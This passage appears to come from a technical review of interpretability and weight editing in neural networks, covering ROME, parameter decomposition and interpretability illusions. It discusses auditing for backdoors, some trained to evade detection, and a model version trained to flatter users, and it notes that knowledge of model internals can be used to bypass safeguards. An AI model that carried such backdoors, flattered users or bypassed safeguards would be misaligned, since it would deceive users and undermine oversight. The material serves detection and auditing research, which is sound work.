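The researchers trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight tables into 38,912 subcomponents, of which only about 10,000 were ever noticeably active. The model needed an average of 205 at each token position. The number in use hardly changed when they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available. In the same kind of test, transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders, kept adding features as their dictionaries grew. This supports the claim that VPD finds divisions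 that exist in the model, rather than cutting it into as many pieces as the researchers allow.

Some of the subcomponents span multiple attention heads. In the second layer of this model, a single pair of query and key subcomponents produces attention to recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed this pair's contribution to the attention scores, that attention disappeared from every head where it had been moderate or strong. Researchers had often explained attention to the preceding token by looking for one "previous token head", and one head in this layer fits that description best. Examining each head's W_QK separately would have made one mechanism look like several.

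The decomposition is still a rough account of the model. With only the necessary subcomponents, the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The original's final loss was 2.71. The third requirement also holds only against a weak search. When the search for the most harmful removals ran for 320 steps instead of 20, the difference from the original's outputs rose from 0.83 to 40.2, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means identical. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because a strong search can exploit tiny effects that don't matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

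The choice of test can change the explanation considerably. For a text containing "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">". For this prediction, 14 subcomponents were enough when all the others were removed, but not when the researchers removed adversarially chosen combinations of the others. A search that took such combinations into account kept 162 subcomponents for the same prediction after "< u", so the shorter explanation had left out most of the computation.

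### Changing every emoticon by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues then used the decomposition to edit the model. They chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", but not when the same character appears elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit of "o". After a colon that starts an emoticon, the edited model strongly favours "o", which completes the emoticon ":o".

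They compared this edit with LoRA, a common way to train a model further by adding a small set of weights. Trained on just 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. The researchers also describe the example as cherry-picked, since they looked for a task for which the model seemed to use only a few subcomponents. The edit does show that they could predict the effect of a change from their reading of the weights. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, combined the two approaches by training selected subcomponents. Results improved when it trained only the subcomponent whose description mentioned German alone.

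### Connecting weights to recorded features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue for using a model's activations to decide how to divide its weights. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a dictionary of features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and ties each feature to one subcomponent, which switches on only when that feature is active. ASPD trains the active subcomponents to reproduce the output of the weight table they come from. In a deep model, this gives a much more direct signal than VPD's check on the final output of the whole model.

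Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one weight table from each of three models. In the first test, a language model had to pick out, from five texts, the only one that doesn't activate a given subcomponent. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. In the second, they chose a feature, removed the subcomponents that affected it most, and measured how much the feature changed relative to all others. They divided this by the result of removing random subcomponents, so a score of 1 means no better than random.

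| Model | Intruder found, ASPD | Intruder found, VPD | Precision of edits, ASPD | Precision of edits, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% | 6.7 | 0.9 |

When they targeted several features at once in the Qwen model, ASPD scored 11.1 and VPD scored 0.8. However, these edits were precise only compared with random ones. In the single-feature test on Qwen, the target changed only 0.053 times as much as other features, before the researchers divided by the result for random edits. The comparison with VPD also relies on their own use of the method on isolated tables, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model.

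Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight tables of GPT-2 small and looked for the circuit that completes sentences with the right name. They found subcomponents for most of its known steps. The circuit's S-inhibition heads keep later heads from attending to the repeated name. Removing one query and one key subcomponent from the weights of one of these heads largely suppressed its usual attention. But some subcomponents were less specific than the circuit requires. For example, one responded to any token after a name, rather than only to the token after "John".

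### Training a model with few connections

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to be easier to read from the start. Training forced about 999 of every 1,000 weights to be zero, so each unit connected to only a few entries of the residual stream. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed everything the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models, and tests showed they were necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

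A person can follow such a circuit one connection at a time. But these models need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, and their circuits don't directly explain a model already trained in the usual way.

All three approaches still need data. VPD runs the model on text throughout its training, and ASPD learned from the activations for two billion tokens. Gao and colleagues needed examples of a task to decide which connections that task uses. Once VPD has finished, researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact at each distance, but they still get the sign of each subcomponent's usual activation from recorded data.

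### Weight Oracles

Auditors would benefit most from a method that doesn't need to run the model, because a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Recordings of the running model won't reveal the backdoor unless someone happens to include the trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a three-billion-parameter language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another network from its weights alone. Their program converts each row of that network's weights into a list of numbers that the oracle can process like a token, and tags it with the table the row comes from.

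The researchers first tested whether the language model could calculate a small transformer's output from its weights. When it had to calculate a whole MLP at once, accuracy stayed at 45 percent. It had found a shortcut, since the residual stream going into the MLP is enough to predict 45.1 percent of the answers without the MLP's weights. When the language model did one multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled the steps in between, accuracy rose to 99 percent.

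For the audits, they trained the oracle on about 4,400 networks with harmless abnormalities, such as units that are never active. None had a backdoor. They then gave it 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors, asked 13 questions about each, and combined the answers into a score. The AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier, was 0.93 for one standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds. Here are the results within the mixture, along with those of the best handmade statistic:

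| Backdoor | Oracle | Handmade statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| The same, trained to evade such statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| The same, with a much weaker trace in the weights | 0.774 | 0.445 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.744 | 0.516 |

The statistic is better than the oracle at catching the backdoor it was designed for, but close to useless for the last two. An auditor who doesn't know what an attacker did would therefore prefer the oracle, though the oracle's error rate is still far too high for routine use. At the setting that catches 94 percent of the standard backdoors, it also flags 20 percent of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 5 percent of the networks it flagged would actually have one.

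The target networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million. Kabra and colleagues also say that the oracle detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism itself. Consistent with this, an oracle that started from the model trained to calculate outputs had an AUROC of 0.73 on the mixture, lower than one trained from scratch.

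### Giving the numbers to a chatbot

General-purpose language models have also begun to read weights without special training. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the weights of small networks as text, could often tell what the networks had been trained to do. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated these tests with Claude Opus 5.5 on new networks and added controls. Claude recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained. In 14 of 20 attempts, it named the Atari game that a network of 13,586 weights had learned to play.

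The most informative test used three small transformers that predict text one character at a time. One was trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. Claude received only the weights of their middle layers and could write Python code to analyse them. In all 15 runs, its answer included the attention head that measurements had identified as copying earlier text. But it guessed the training language, naming English every time, which was right for only one of the three models.

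Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar divide when Claude read the weights of image classifiers without tools. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights. Claude's calculations were often good. It estimated from stored statistics that one network had received about three training updates, and the correct number was three. In a classifier of CIFAR-10 images, it saw that the weights divide the ten outputs into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs without changing what the network does. Claude found the groups in their new places, but it named the classes according to the usual order and misidentified every pair it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite photograph classifier with 99.57 percent accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

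Most of Ahmed's tests were single runs, and nobody could be expected to trace 125,000 weights without a calculator. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-6 Astra, also without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Kundu got a better result when Claude could compare two versions of a language model, each with about 100 million trainable weights, and run calculations in a sandbox. Claude picked the version trained to flatter users in all six attempts. Astra had failed at a similar task in all four of its attempts.

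## How are weights edited, and can the edit be undone exactly?

Anyone who can load a network's weights can also overwrite them. A change to an activation ends with the run, but a change to a weight affects every run, on every input, until someone reverses it. In the small network, changing the weight from h2 to the output from −2 to −1 gives

y = h1 − h2

The output for (1,1) rises from 0 to 1, and the other three outputs stay the same. The network used to output 1 only when exactly one input was on, and now it does so when at least one is. A researcher could also get an output of 1 by halving h2 during a run on (1,1), but the next run on (1,1) would give 0 again.

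Researchers can easily choose this edit by hand, and they also worked by hand on the curve detectors and the emoticons. Changing one fact in a large language model is harder because they first have to decide which of its many weights to change.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They used causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with random noise. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", restored one activation from the ordinary run and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

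Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject (here "Needle") recovered at most 8.7 points, at layer 15. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. When the researchers held the MLPs at their noisy values, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject and output memorized properties of it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. The exact layers may not be reliable, because Zhang and Nanda found that the peak nearly disappears when words are swapped instead of noise being added.

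### Writing a new fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues changed facts by editing one of those MLPs. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's output weights W as a memory. The activations of the MLP's units form a key k, and the result W·k is the value that the memory returns. An edit should change the value for one key and disturb the others as little as possible. ROME does this in three steps:

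1. **Find the key.** Put 50 short random texts before the subject, record the MLP's units at the subject's last token and average them.
2. **Find the value.** Use gradients to search for an MLP output v that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. **Change the weights:**

Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − W·k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ·k)

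Here C = K·Kᵀ, where the columns of K are keys the model uses on ordinary text, sampled from Wikipedia. "Rank one" means that every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

The small network's output weights, (1, −2), can serve as W, with the activations of h1 and h2 as keys. The aim is an output of v = 1 for the input (1,1), whose key is (2, 1) and whose present output is 0. The keys for the four inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), so C has the rows (6, 2) and (2, 1). This makes C⁻¹k = (0, 1) and Λ = 1, and the new weights are

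(1, −2) + 1·(0, 1) = (1, −1),

the same edit as before. Without C, the formula would give (1.4, −1.8). That also produces 1 for (1,1), but it raises the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0) to 1.4.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that they compiled for the purpose. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and checked how often it gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, both for the original prompt and for rewordings. They also checked similar subjects, for which the model should still prefer the true answer:

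| Method | False answer preferred | Same, reworded prompt | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, in which a second network predicts the change | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |

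All four methods could insert the statement, but only ROME did so across rewordings without affecting many similar subjects. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he collaborated with "a fellow physician", and its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same. However, volunteers found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models with limited fine-tuning. The edits also work in only one direction, so editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark.

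*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to a language model that isn't a transformer.

### Editing works where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. On average, it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, the location tracing had identified, and they took this as confirmation of the tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with editing success for each fact and found almost no relation between them.

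They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that researchers usually edit. For each fact and layer, they measured the success of an edit as

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, the score had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing result, and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the score. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

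ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But they got similar results when they scored reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried tasks for which the location of a fact should matter more, such as erasing it. Across all tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variance. They used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

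In the small network, an edit can succeed in more than one place. Instead of changing the output weight of h2, a researcher can halve its two input weights and its bias. This halves h2 for every input, and the output is again h1 − h2. In a transformer, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, though they didn't test this explanation. Like forcing a unit on, a successful edit is only weak evidence of where the model normally gets its answer.

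Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgments, uses ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit.

### Damage from repeated edits

A single ROME edit disturbs little else, but the damage from many edits can add up. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) tested two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, by editing thousands of facts at once. Both substantially reduced the models' scores in mathematics, sentiment classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *ManiEdit* (2026), the methods AnyEdit and RECT brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 successive edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports milder damage from RECT, with noticeable drops on tests of coding and science.

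Each of these papers proposes a new method that does better in its own tests. With *FisherEdit*'s method, for example, perplexity rose only slightly, from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, especially since the results for RECT differ so much between papers. But all the papers report that older methods can damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

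One proposed explanation is that activations vary greatly along some directions and hardly at all along others. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), even a small weight change can overwhelm the weak signal along a direction where activations hardly vary. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how side effects build up by applying the same 100 edits in three different orders without restoring the weights in between. Barez and colleagues warn that people can use knowledge of a model's internals to bypass or weaken its safeguards.

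### When weight changes and activation changes agree

Halving h2 in every run has exactly the same effect as changing its output weight from −2 to −1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves more generally that removing a direction from the activation of one attention head or MLP gives the same result as removing it from the weights that read this activation. In five small transformers, the results of the two methods differed by at most 0.0000077 logits, which is rounding error, while the typical margin between the two candidate answers was 3.9 to 8.5 logits.

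Researchers often compare less closely matched experiments, though, such as patching a part's activation and ablating its weights. The results can disagree because patching changes only what differs between the source and destination inputs. Suppose the sign of a score determines the answer, and two parts each add 1 to the score on the source and −0.5 on the destination, giving total scores of 2 and −1.

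| Change to one part, on the destination | Score | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | |
| Patch from the source | 0.5 | yes |
| Ablate | −0.5 | no |

The patching results suggest that either part can control the answer, but neither appears necessary in the ablations. Khemais found a similar mismatch in a trained network. Patching one MLP's output changed the answer in 85 percent of 20 test pairs, but with the weights behind that output ablated, the network still answered 57 percent of the destination-type inputs correctly.

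Removing more weights can replace one error with the opposite error. Khemais trained the networks to look up the value for a key. Plain prompts showed the key itself, and coded prompts showed it in a fixed code that the network had to undo. After Khemais removed one direction from one head, a network decoded keys that weren't in code, so it answered 93 percent of the plain prompts incorrectly. When Khemais also removed directions from the MLP in the same layer, the network stopped decoding, so it answered the plain prompts correctly but got 97.7 percent of the coded ones wrong.

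The theory predicts such joint removals less well because removing a head also changes the input to the MLP after it. In the first 14 cases, a threshold for the size of this interaction seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones. The threshold failed when Khemais tested 25 more cases, and the paper withdraws it. Predictions still tend to be less accurate when the interaction is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between interaction size and accuracy.

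### Copying weights between models

The methods can also give different answers about where training has changed a model. Suppose someone has the original small network and the edited one, but doesn't know what the edit was. The activations of h1 and h2 are the same in both networks, so copying either activation between the networks has no effect. Copying all the weights of h2, including its output weight, transfers the whole change.

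Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used this idea on pairs of Llama models, each made up of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They first found a direction in the trained model's activations that represents an instruction, such as to write only in capital letters. Then they copied the weights of one head or MLP unit from the trained model into the base model and gave the base model that instruction. They measured how much closer the copied weights brought the base model's activations to this direction, as a share of the gap between the two models.

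They also copied activations between the models in the same way. For the capital-letters instruction in a model with 3 billion parameters, activation patching mainly found attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching found more MLP units in early layers. Few parts ranked highly in both. Ablating a small number of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it, and copying the weights of the early MLP units restored much more.

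Sun and colleagues conclude that the early units produce the signal and the heads gather it and pass it on. To check this, they traced which units supply the 20 most important heads. On average, about half of these units were among those that weight patching had found, but across all six instructions in the study, the figure was only 35 percent. The study includes only instructions for which the researchers could find a reliable direction, and the method requires two versions of a model.

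The exact test is also slow, taking about 20 days of computing to cover every MLP unit of a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 units included only 49 percent of the exact test's top 1,000.

### Undoing an edit

The simplest way to undo an edit exactly is to write the old values back. Before editing, researchers can copy the whole file or only the weights they will change. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changes one table of about 10 million weights. After restoring the old values, researchers can compare the file with the original byte by byte.

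Subtracting an edit may not restore the original weights exactly, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Many language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only multiples of 1/128, or 0.0078125. Adding 1 to a weight of 0.01 gives 1.01, which the computer rounds to 1.0078125. Subtracting 1 then leaves 0.0078125, about 22 percent less than the original weight. After the same two steps, a weight of 0.003 would become 0. Smaller edits usually cause smaller errors, but subtracting them may still not restore the exact weight.

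Someone who has only the edited model can't restore the original weights or subtract the change, because they have neither. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can be used to identify which layer it changed.

Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving the original weights alone and storing the change separately, as an adapter. In LoRA, the adapter consists of two small tables, A and B, and a layer computes

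output = W·x + B·(A·x)

Without the second term, the layer works exactly as before. Developers sometimes add B·A to W to make the model run faster. If they don't keep a copy of W, rounding can again prevent them from recovering it exactly.

Restoring the weights doesn't remove activations that the edited network left in memory. When a language model generates text, the program usually saves the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a conversation continues after the weights are restored, later tokens still use keys and values from the edited network. Researchers have to clear this cache and rerun the whole text, and also remove any hooks that change activations.

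### Why the same weights can give different outputs

Even with its weights restored exactly, a model may answer the same prompt differently, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects rounding. In bfloat16, (0.01 + 1) − 1 gives 0.0078125, while 0.01 + (1 − 1) gives 0.01. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order also matters in a 32-bit format, although the errors are much smaller.

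A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, computes them in parallel and combines the results. How it splits them often depends on the batch, the group of requests it processes together. A company's server groups requests as they arrive, so the same prompt may share a batch with different requests each time (*LLM-42*, 2026). Sums can also vary between runs with an identical batch, but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes the operations responsible as uncommon in modern language models. In models with many experts, other requests can also affect which experts process a token, according to *DiFR* (2025).

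The differences are usually too small to change the most probable token. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and all the text after that point may change. In 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and always took the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

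He rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. *LLM-42* generates text with the fast kernels, then checks the tokens using sums in a fixed order and redoes any that might vary. *God Does Not Play Dice* has language models write new kernels and accepts only those whose results don't depend on the batch.

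These methods don't guarantee the same result on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of GPUs may use different kernels and round differently inside their circuits.

Researchers should therefore check an undo by comparing the weights instead of generated text. To measure an edit's effect, they can run the edited and unedited models on the same hardware with the same batch, and repeat the unedited run to see how much its output varies without the edit.

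Restoring the weights does not undo anything the edited model has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file through connected software. It also does not change copies of the edited weights on other people's computers.

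## When do these experiments mislead?

An experiment can go exactly as planned and still give a false picture of how a network works if it puts the network in a state that no input produces. In the small network, ordinary inputs put the middle layer, (h1, h2), in only three states: (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Patching one unit at a time can also produce (0,1), (1,1) and (2,0), with outputs of −2, −1 and 2. No values of x1 and x2 lead to these states, because h2 is zero when h1 is at most 1 and equals h1 − 1 when h1 is larger.

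This casts doubt on the earlier result that the account in which h1 detects whether at least one input is on, and h2 whether both are, failed 12 of 32 interchange tests. Those 12 are exactly the tests that put the network in an impossible state. The account describes ordinary runs correctly and is wrong only about what the network would do in states that never occur.

### States that no input produces

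Researchers call such a combination of activations an off-distribution state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that single-unit swaps are certain to avoid these states only if every combination of the units' natural values occurs naturally. In the small network, h1 takes three values and h2 takes two, but only three of the six possible combinations occur naturally.

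Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding a mean-difference direction, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradients to search for directions along which swapping activations changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. For each method, they computed how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to become a set of natural ones. With all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between sets of natural activations. They don't report what share of individual interventions pushes activations outside the natural range, and they stress that leaving this range doesn't by itself make a conclusion wrong.

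A change is harmless to claims about the output if it has no effect on later layers. The small network's output weights are 1 and −2, so adding (2, 1) to the middle layer changes y by 2 − 2 = 0. If the layer's values were (1, 0), they become (3, 1), which no input produces, and y stays at 1. But the same change could mislead someone who is studying h2 alone, because it switches h2 on where it is normally off. Grant and colleagues therefore judge harm relative to a particular claim, and they have no general method for recognizing harmful changes.

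Other changes wake a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive in ordinary runs. In an example that Grant and colleagues built by hand, the activations of three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The researchers added the mean difference between the classes to both class-B states:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
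|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states now count as class A, but in case 1 this does not confirm that the added direction carries the class. The whole score comes from unit 3, which is off for every natural state. Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states switches unit 3 off, and the score falls to zero.

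The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the context supplies a number. When that number is below 0.75, the altered state gives class A, as intended. Above 0.75, the network switches to class C, which it never predicts in ordinary runs when the number is below 1. A researcher who tried only values below 0.75 would miss this, and nobody can try every context.

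To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, the penalty grows with the distance between the altered activation and the average of natural activations that already have the values the swap is meant to produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent either way. Directions learned this way also worked better on groups of classes left out of training. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, so they also suggest checking which ReLUs an intervention switches on.

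### The subspace illusion

Patching along a direction can give exactly the predicted output and still identify the wrong direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three units:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3

Only H3 carries the signal. H1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, because its output weight is zero. H2 could change the output but is dormant, because it never varies. Suppose a researcher patches from the run on 5 into the run on 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between H1 and H2:

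1. Read both runs along v. The activations (5, 0, 5) give 5/√2, and (1, 0, 1) give 1/√2.
2. Multiply the difference, 4/√2, by v. The result is (2, 2, 0).
3. Add this to the activations of the run on 1, which become (3, 2, 1).
4. Compute the output: 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

This is exactly the output for the input 5. H1 supplied the difference between the two inputs, and H2 turned it into a change in the output. The result makes v seem to carry the input's value, although neither H1 nor H2 affects the output in an ordinary run.

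Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 that seemed to encode which of two names comes first, but it lay in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. They argue that nearly every MLP between two parts that exchange a feature probably contains such a direction, because a large share of the possible changes to an MLP's units don't affect its output. They also found a direction for the same information that held up in further tests, so they don't reject the method altogether.

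The illusion may also explain why fact edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little effect. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, so an edit can work by activating a dormant direction, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Makelov and colleagues test for illusions by splitting v into a part that the output weights ignore and a remainder, then patching along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, they consider v illusory. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that H3, the one direction that both sides consider correct, fails this test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights ignore, and the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along H3 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remainder changes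 it only to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the effect.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, which Makelov and colleagues had based on changes in the logit difference. Patching along the MLP directions produced the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard such a low rate as a failure to find anything. They also object to the word "illusion", because they think the patches reveal real facts about how the network responds.

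The reply is a good reason not to rely on this test alone, but the problem remains in the copying network, where the patch along v works through a unit that is zero for every input. Checking for off-distribution states isn't enough to detect the problem either, because patching H3 alone also gives an impossible state, (1, 0, 5), when H1 and H3 are always equal. The H3 patch is trustworthy because it acts through a unit that also determines the output in ordinary runs.

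### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if a circuit works only through its normal pathways, another circuit can be just as good. In an earlier version of the small network, h3 was a copy of h2 and the output was y = h1 − 2·max(h2, h3). The circuit could be either h1 and h2 or h1 and h3, since each pair gives the right output for all four inputs when the remaining unit is set to zero. Both circuits are as small as possible, and swapping h2 and h3 changes nothing in the network, so any choice between them would be arbitrary.

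*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through an equivalent case and shows how a further intervention settles it. Forcing h3 to 1 in the run on (0,1) changes y from 1 to −1, but someone who left h3 out of the circuit would predict no change. Only the circuit with all three units predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large network, where backup heads can take over after an ablation, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

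Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests. They found them both when they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it and when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, even in networks with random weights. Many circuits remained after they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal.

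Researchers who start from an algorithm must also decide how to match its variables to activations. The account of the small network described earlier has two variables, "at least one input on" and "both inputs on". The same 32 swaps give different results depending on the match:

| What each variable corresponds to | Swaps predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One unit, h1 or h2 | 20 of 32 |
| One direction, (1, 0) or (1, 1) | 30 of 32 |
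| Any rule, including a lookup table | 32 of 32 |

With directions, the two failures are swaps that combine "both on" with "none on", which is a contradiction. A lookup table maps this combination to a state with the right output, such as (4, 2), which gives 4 − 4 = 0. The account then passes every test without being any more accurate.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted rules can match any network to any algorithm. A perfect score would then be no evidence that the network runs the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear rules, such as directions, because they suspect that networks represent features linearly. Their scores are informative only to the extent that this is true. Once researchers allow nonlinear rules, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide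 how much extra complexity a better score justifies.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions involved. A scan covers so many spots that some will match by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and some saliency maps have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

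The paper's own experiments compare probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomized copies of it, using

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. The lowest possible p is about 0.01 with 100 random networks, and 20 are enough to get just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For probes that predicted parts of speech, the test found a difference only in the middle layers. Probes on random networks can do well because the words themselves contain much of this information, and random layers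 preserve it.

Another experiment examined the claim that language models learn a map of the world. Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. For comparison, the researchers randomized the model's layers but kept the list of numbers stored for each token. A probe using only these lists explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. Trained layers did better than random ones, and by the end of the model the gap was about 25 times the typical variation among random networks. Training the layers does add spatial information, but comparing the probe only with guessing would attribute to them much information that was already in the stored lists.

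The result for film reviews shows that the accuracy of these probes is poor evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may still have learned something.

### How much circuits change with the data

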